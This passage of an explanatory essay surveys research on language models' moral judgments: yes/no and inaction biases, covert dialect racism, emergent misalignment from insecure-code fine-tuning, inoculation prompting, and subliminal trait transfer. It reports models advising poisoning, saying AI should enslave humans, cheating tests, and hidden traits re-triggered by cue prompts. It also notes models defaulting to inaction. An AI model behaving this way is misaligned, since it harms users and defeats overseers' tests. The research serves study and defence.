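That defense covers only some of the results. According to Dolan, the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Staying in a job is not morally safer than quitting just because it requires no action. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but not arranging it if it isn't. If the patient's condition and the risks are the same, at least one of these answers is bad advice.

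Uncertainty is a better reason for restraint, because a chatbot knows little about the user's life and some actions can't be undone. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* points out that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an action, so a person who weighs costs and benefits may not choose the option with the best result. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient delays treatment. A cautious adviser would consider which mistake is easier to undo, and would sometimes recommend acting.

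### How much the wording matters

Critics argue that many moral tests for language models measure how the models respond to the format of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about these models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld".

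An answer to a single version of a dilemma can also reflect several tendencies. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull it. GPT-4o said "yes" 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. o1-mini may give more weight to saving lives, be more willing to act or simply say "yes" more readily. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* notes that people's answers to trolley cases are ambiguous in the same way.

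This criticism supports Cheung and colleagues' second and third studies more than it undermines them, because the researchers varied the wording on purpose in those studies, and the "no" bias is itself a finding about wording. The criticism is a bigger problem for the first study's comparison of altruism. Giving people and models identical questions does not make the comparison fair if the wording affects models much more, since the gap between people and models then depends on which wording the researchers happened to choose.

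Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated some of these effects in newer models. He gave ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models 20 dilemmas, in more than 1.35 million trials. He asked both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", and listed "yes" first in half the prompts and "no" first in the rest. A model scores −1 if it always answers "no" to both questions, and +1 if it always answers "yes".

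Answering without reasoning first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first. Huang's results imply a score of −0.49 when it listed "no" first. The two scores separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position:

- pull of the word = (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70
- pull of the position = (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21

So the model strongly favored the word "no" and slightly favored whichever word came last. Letting it reason before answering moved its overall score 0.70 closer to zero.

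Other models had different biases. GPT-5.6-Luna scored close to zero on the ordinary comparison (−0.08), but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it leaned toward affirming whatever the question proposed (0.42). A developer who checked only for a "no" bias would have missed this. Across the models, such biases were largest in dilemmas on which a model was nearly undecided.

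Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. The answering models clearly chose a side 97.5% of the time, and their choices closely matched ratings they had given on numerical scales (a typical correlation of 0.87). The models therefore seem to have fairly stable views that a forced "yes" or "no" distorts. The "no" bias may matter less to a person who asks for advice in ordinary language than to a company whose software acts on one-word answers.

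### Inaction in newer models

Huang did not retest the preference for inaction, but Lee and colleagues did, using 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend can put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your decision, and the question is whether you will have them do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering "yes" to both means intervening each time, while answering "no" to both means doing nothing each time, although the deer suffers in the first case and dies quickly in the second. One "yes" and one "no" express a consistent view about whether the deer should be put down.

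| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The preference for inaction persists in some newer models but not all. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more likely to intervene both times than to do nothing both times. In the three model families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model answered "no" to both less often.

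These rates probably overstate how often the problem occurs, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. Across the eight models in their main test, the rate of answering "no" to both averaged 30% on these dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample of all the dilemmas they had written. They had no human participants, so the rates can't show amplification. Doing nothing always meant answering "no", so a model biased toward that word would seem to prefer inaction. Given Huang's results, this may explain part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 18%.

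Asking the eight models to reason had mixed effects. When they thought step by step, "no" to both fell from 30% to 14%, but "yes" to both rose from 6% to 14%. "No" to both rose to 40% when they gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and to 57% when they gave a tentative answer and then imagined the situation with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that first leans toward inaction may then use its reasoning to justify that answer.

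### Racism that feedback training hid

Fine-tuning can also correct a flaw in one kind of situation and leave it in another. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models short texts, such as tweets, in either African American English or standard American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart began "I am so happy when I wake up". The models predicted what the writer was like from prompts that never mentioned race. The researchers then compared these predictions with stereotypes that Americans had expressed in studies from 1933 to 2012.

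The models' descriptions were closest to the 2012 stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans, but closest to those of 1933 when it only showed the dialect. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The contrast was especially sharp in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, whose strongest associations were all positive for African Americans and all negative for the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training hides the racism without removing it.

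The prejudice also affected decisions. Hofmann and colleagues scored 84 occupations by how strongly the models linked them to African American English compared with standard English. The average score was −0.046, where zero means no difference, a small but statistically significant lean toward speakers of standard English. The models linked African American English least to jobs such as professor and economist, and most to jobs such as cook and guard. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that the bias was not simply a response to nonstandard writing in general.

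Hofmann and colleagues describe the models' hidden stereotypes as more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. This doesn't establish that the models amplified human prejudice, because the people in those experiments were asked openly about race and may have concealed some of their views. It would be fairer to compare the models with people who judged the writers of the same tweets.

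Human feedback could easily miss this prejudice. A rater can recognize an insult to Black people in a single answer, but seeing that a model judges a dialect harshly requires comparing two answers, as in Collier's test at St George's. Raters may also misjudge the dialect, as the people who labeled tweets as offensive did. The models' training data also contain little of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that data filters remove it disproportionately, leaving it in as little as 0.007 to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. This may be why later models could favor Black names in hiring tests and still be prejudiced against the dialect.

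Newer evidence confirms the prejudice but casts some doubt on the idea that it is hidden. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions more negatively, especially when they saw both versions together, as a recruiter comparing candidates might. Telling the models which dialect they were reading made the bias worse.

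Kondapally and colleagues got that last result by naming a dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues found that naming African Americans as a group produced kinder descriptions. The two findings seem to conflict, but developers may have trained models to speak well of African Americans without changing how the models judge the way many African Americans speak.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the prejudice by fine-tuning Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the bias on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them side by side.

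## Models that generalize from a few bad examples or from a teacher's hidden traits

Fine-tuning did less than intended to counter dialect bias, but it can also unintentionally change a model's behavior on subjects that weren't in the training data.

### Insecure code and its side effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an accidental discovery in *Emergent Misalignment*. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that hackers could exploit, without any mention of the weakness. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model learned to write insecure code but also gave alarming answers on other subjects. It suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze, and it said that AI should enslave humans.

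Researchers call such answers misaligned because they conflict with human values, and call the effect emergent because nobody trained the model to give them. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code.

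The insecure-code model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so fine-tuning had not simply removed its safeguards. Betley and colleagues also found that it gave malicious answers to innocent questions, such as what it wished for, much more often than models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original work. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned.

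The teaching control is the more informative one because its answers were the same insecure code. If the models had learned only how to write bad code, both datasets should have had the same effect. The effects seem to have differed because of what the code suggests about its author. A programmer who hides a weakness in a stranger's software is careless or malicious, while one who writes a bad example for a teacher is being helpful.

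A few insecure answers can be strong evidence of malice, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a learner starts with a 1% probability that the answers come from a malicious assistant rather than a helpful one. The malicious assistant hides a security weakness in 80% of its answers, and the helpful one introduces one by mistake in 5%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 16. The probability of malice rises to 14% after one example, 72% after two and 98% after three. If the user asked for the weakness, both assistants would supply it, and the probability would stay at 1%.

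This calculation would make malice nearly certain after 6,000 examples, but the real models still gave mostly normal answers, so fine-tuning doesn't literally perform it. The calculation still helps explain how a fault in one domain can spread to others, and why the same act spreads with some requests but not others.

### A bad character or a nearby situation?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to be active on one kind of text. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become most active after fine-tuning on bad advice and turned each one up or down.

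Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. The most powerful was named the "toxic persona" feature because it was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other features represented sarcasm or satire.

On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes a nasty character more active because a more active nasty character makes insecure code more likely, and the model takes on the character's other habits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Turning up a single feature made as many as 62% of a model's answers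 misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when it had no bad examples to copy. They trained it with reinforcement learning, using only a score that rewarded wrong answers, and its written reasoning sometimes included references to a "bad boy persona". The experiment tested whether misalignment depends on subtle traces of malice in the wording of bad examples, which usually come from another language model told to give wrong answers.

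Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent relationship between the two.

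Keeping the content of the training data but changing its format, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In another test, the researchers identified the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, then removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing its own misalignment direction instead lowered them to 1.3%, so the two datasets had not produced the same internal change.

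Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported each model's best-performing layer, so the correlation overstates how predictable single answers are. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterward.

Closeness to the training data helps explain where the bad behavior appears, but not why a model trained on bad code recommends antifreeze muffins rather than just giving poor advice. The persona account explains that, but it has trouble explaining why harmless training data can also cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced misalignment by training GPT-4.1 to profess unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Perhaps such answers resemble those of the sarcastic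 characters that Wang and colleagues found. The two accounts are compatible if the model learns a bad character but plays it mainly in situations like those it trained on.

### How much good data reverses the effect

Wang and colleagues reversed the effect by training the insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it for the same number of steps on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%, although the original fault had nothing to do with health.

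These figures, however, come from ordinary test questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good data can leave the fault in place for situations that resemble the bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. None of the model's answers to a user bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were.

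They also mixed insecure code with good answers to ordinary chat requests. Then they asked the test questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
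| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training on the good data afterward worked better than mixing it in. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time even with the Python instruction, though that was still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching control behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the user claimed to be preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o models did so only 0.3% of the time.

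### Asking for the bad behavior during training

If a legitimate request keeps training on insecure code from worsening a model's other behavior, developers could add such requests to their training data. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. The developer leaves the bad answers unchanged, puts an instruction before them that asks for the bad behavior, and removes the instruction after training. Because the instruction already accounts for the behavior, training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change.

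In a simple demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained models on Spanish math answers written in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish," the models later answered in English but still often used capitals. For the harder cases, the researchers used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant," which almost eliminated broad misalignment from insecure code, cheating on tests and the unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviors, such as writing insecure code. An instruction of similar length that didn't mention the fault had no such benefit.

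Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the narrow fault itself, in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small model, Qwen 2, on programming answers that all cheated by working only for the one test shown. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems properly after training than before. It had apparently learned something useful about writing code from the cheating answers without learning to cheat.

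Wichers and colleagues found that the best prompts were usually those that most strongly produced the bad behavior in the model before training. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. In a fifth, none of the prompts made the model cheat before training, so this measure could not rank them. The effects of wording are hard to predict. Against flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

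The method requires developers to know the fault in advance and be able to describe it. A company could inoculate against insecure code, but not against a prejudice that nobody there had noticed. Early experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training. The method also made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

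The most serious limit of inoculation is that the fault can return when a later prompt resembles the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. The model said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format of those 90 questions. They also trained ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of these copies claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time. When the instruction was restored, the nine copies in which inoculation had worked claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

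An inoculation prompt brings back somewhat less misalignment if the model was trained on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against false answers to trivia questions, then asked it general questions with the inoculation prompt present. About 12% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, compared with about 22% if another model had written them. This finding is relevant to production models because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in their reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers.

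Later work has looked for ways to predict or prevent these relapses. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the bad behavior if it produces internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's. Similarity in internal activity predicted relapses better than similarity in wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training and used an invented word as the cue. Every related prompt it tested still raised misalignment, and telling the model that the cue did not apply often failed to help. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reported that many inoculation prompts don't produce the bad behavior, perhaps because the models refuse, and proposed small sets of added weights as an alternative.

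Inoculation therefore seems to confine a fault more than remove it. That can still help, since most users will never type anything like the cue. But an ordinary safety test can't show which other phrases will trigger the fault.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A reviewer who understands security could find the weaknesses in Betley's training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case in which there seems to be nothing to find. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

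- Tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
- Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
- Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
- Fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
- Ask the student what its favorite animal is.

The student model often names the teacher's favorite animal. In the strongest result that Nief and colleagues report with Qwen's standard instructions, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to 50%. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Betley and colleagues, by contrast, made models misaligned using numbers such as 666 and 1488, which have sinister associations that a person can recognize.

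*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separated the influence of the teacher from the influence of the text it worked on. The teacher determined whether the student became more or less misaligned, and the data determined the size of the change. Most other follow-ups test for traits such as a favorite animal, where the answers are easy to count, so much less is known about how reliably moral faults pass from teacher to student this way.

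### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with identical weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In outline, it works like this:

- The teacher acquires its trait through a small change in its weights, *d*.
- This changes its outputs on some unrelated task by about *Jd*, where *J* measures how much each output responds to each weight.
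- The student takes one small training step toward the teacher's new outputs. Its weights change by *ηJᵀJd*, where *η* is the size of the step.
- Multiplying the two changes together gives *d* · *ηJᵀJd* = *η*|*Jd*|², which can't be negative.

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, and they move closer whenever the change in the teacher's weights affects the outputs. If the teacher learned its trait through a small training step, the student's step will not weaken that trait and will usually strengthen it.

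For example, a model might have only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its preference for cats is *a*, and its output on a number task is *a* + *b*. Training a teacher to like cats raises its *a* to 1, so its output on the number task also rises to 1. Training a student only to match that output raises both its weights equally, because both affect the output equally, until each reaches 0.5. The student then has half the teacher's preference for cats, even though its training task was unrelated to cats.

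Now suppose the student comes from a different model, whose output on the number task is *b* − *a*. Training it to output 1 raises *b* to 0.5 and lowers *a* to −0.5, so its preference for cats falls. The theorem's guarantee does not apply here because this student's output depends on the weights in a different way.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes how a teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits, while the student saw only random noise and learned to match extra teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student still became better at recognizing digits.

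The theorem covers only a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that real training takes many steps, and later steps need not keep moving the student toward the teacher. A teacher that has changed a lot may pass on a smaller share of what it learned.

### Students from another base model

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences pass between two different models, Qwen and OLMo. The table shows how often students named each animal.

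| Animal | OLMo before | OLMo after training on Qwen's numbers | Qwen before | Qwen after training on OLMo's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Dog | 11.9% | 13.2% | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| Tiger | 11.3% | 6.2% | 8.4% | 2.6% |

None of the preferences clearly transferred, and several students named the teacher's favorite less often than before.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a skill also passed to a student from the teacher's base model but not to one from another model family. A teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated requests, and the students trained on those answers. The student from the same base model improved its letter-counting accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points in a modified version of the training. The student from the other family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before.

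More sensitive experiments have since found some transfer between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many small models that differed in their initial random weights, their training data or both. They counted how many students preferred their teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group whose teacher had no such preference.

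| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. Before training, the Llama model had named cats in none of 1,000 answers.

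A shared base model therefore makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary. This is evidence against the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must start from the same weights. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that a shared start is enough.

### What carries the trait

How often the teacher uses each number may carry some of the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the original effect, but OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so what carries the trait seems to vary between models.

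Training seems to reproduce in the student part of the internal effect that an instruction has on the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured how an instruction to have some trait shifted a teacher's internal activity. The students never saw the instruction, but their internal activity shifted in the same direction, on average 26% as far.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is entirely an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation.

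Nief and colleagues' finding about context is harder to dismiss. Their student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as during training, but in only 13% without them. A hidden trait, like a fault that good data has covered up, may not appear unless the test resembles the training.

### Telling the two apart

Emergent misalignment amplifies a fault that is visible in the training data. The examples show one kind of bad act, and the model extends it to other situations because of what the act suggests about the person who does it. Any model trained on enough text about programmers and villains can do this, so the same datasets have produced emergent misalignment in GPT, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models. In subliminal learning, a reader would see nothing suspicious in the numbers the teacher generates, and the student acquires the trait mainly because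 its weights respond to training in the same way as the teacher's.

If a model turns bad after fine-tuning, its developer could use this difference to look for the cause by training an unrelated model on the same data. If the unrelated model also turns bad, the examples probably contain a visible fault. If only models related to the teacher turn bad, a hidden trait is more likely. The test is less reliable when the data is ordinary prose than when it is numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through text, even though researchers had filtered out any mention of those preferences.

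The remedies differ too. Removing the insecure code, or adding a request that explains it, prevents most of the harmful generalization from bad examples. Filtering can't be relied on to stop a student model from picking up a teacher's hidden traits, though Tan and colleagues report early signs that inoculation prompts help. Choosing a teacher from another model family should weaken this transfer considerably, but developers often train new models on the outputs of their own older ones, which are the most likely to share a base with them.

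As far as anyone knows, children are exposed only to the first kind of spread. A boy who sees his father cheat on his taxes may decide that people like them don't bother with honesty, and start lying at school. But a child isn't known to pick up a parent's dishonesty by copying out unrelated material, such as the parent's list of phone numbers.
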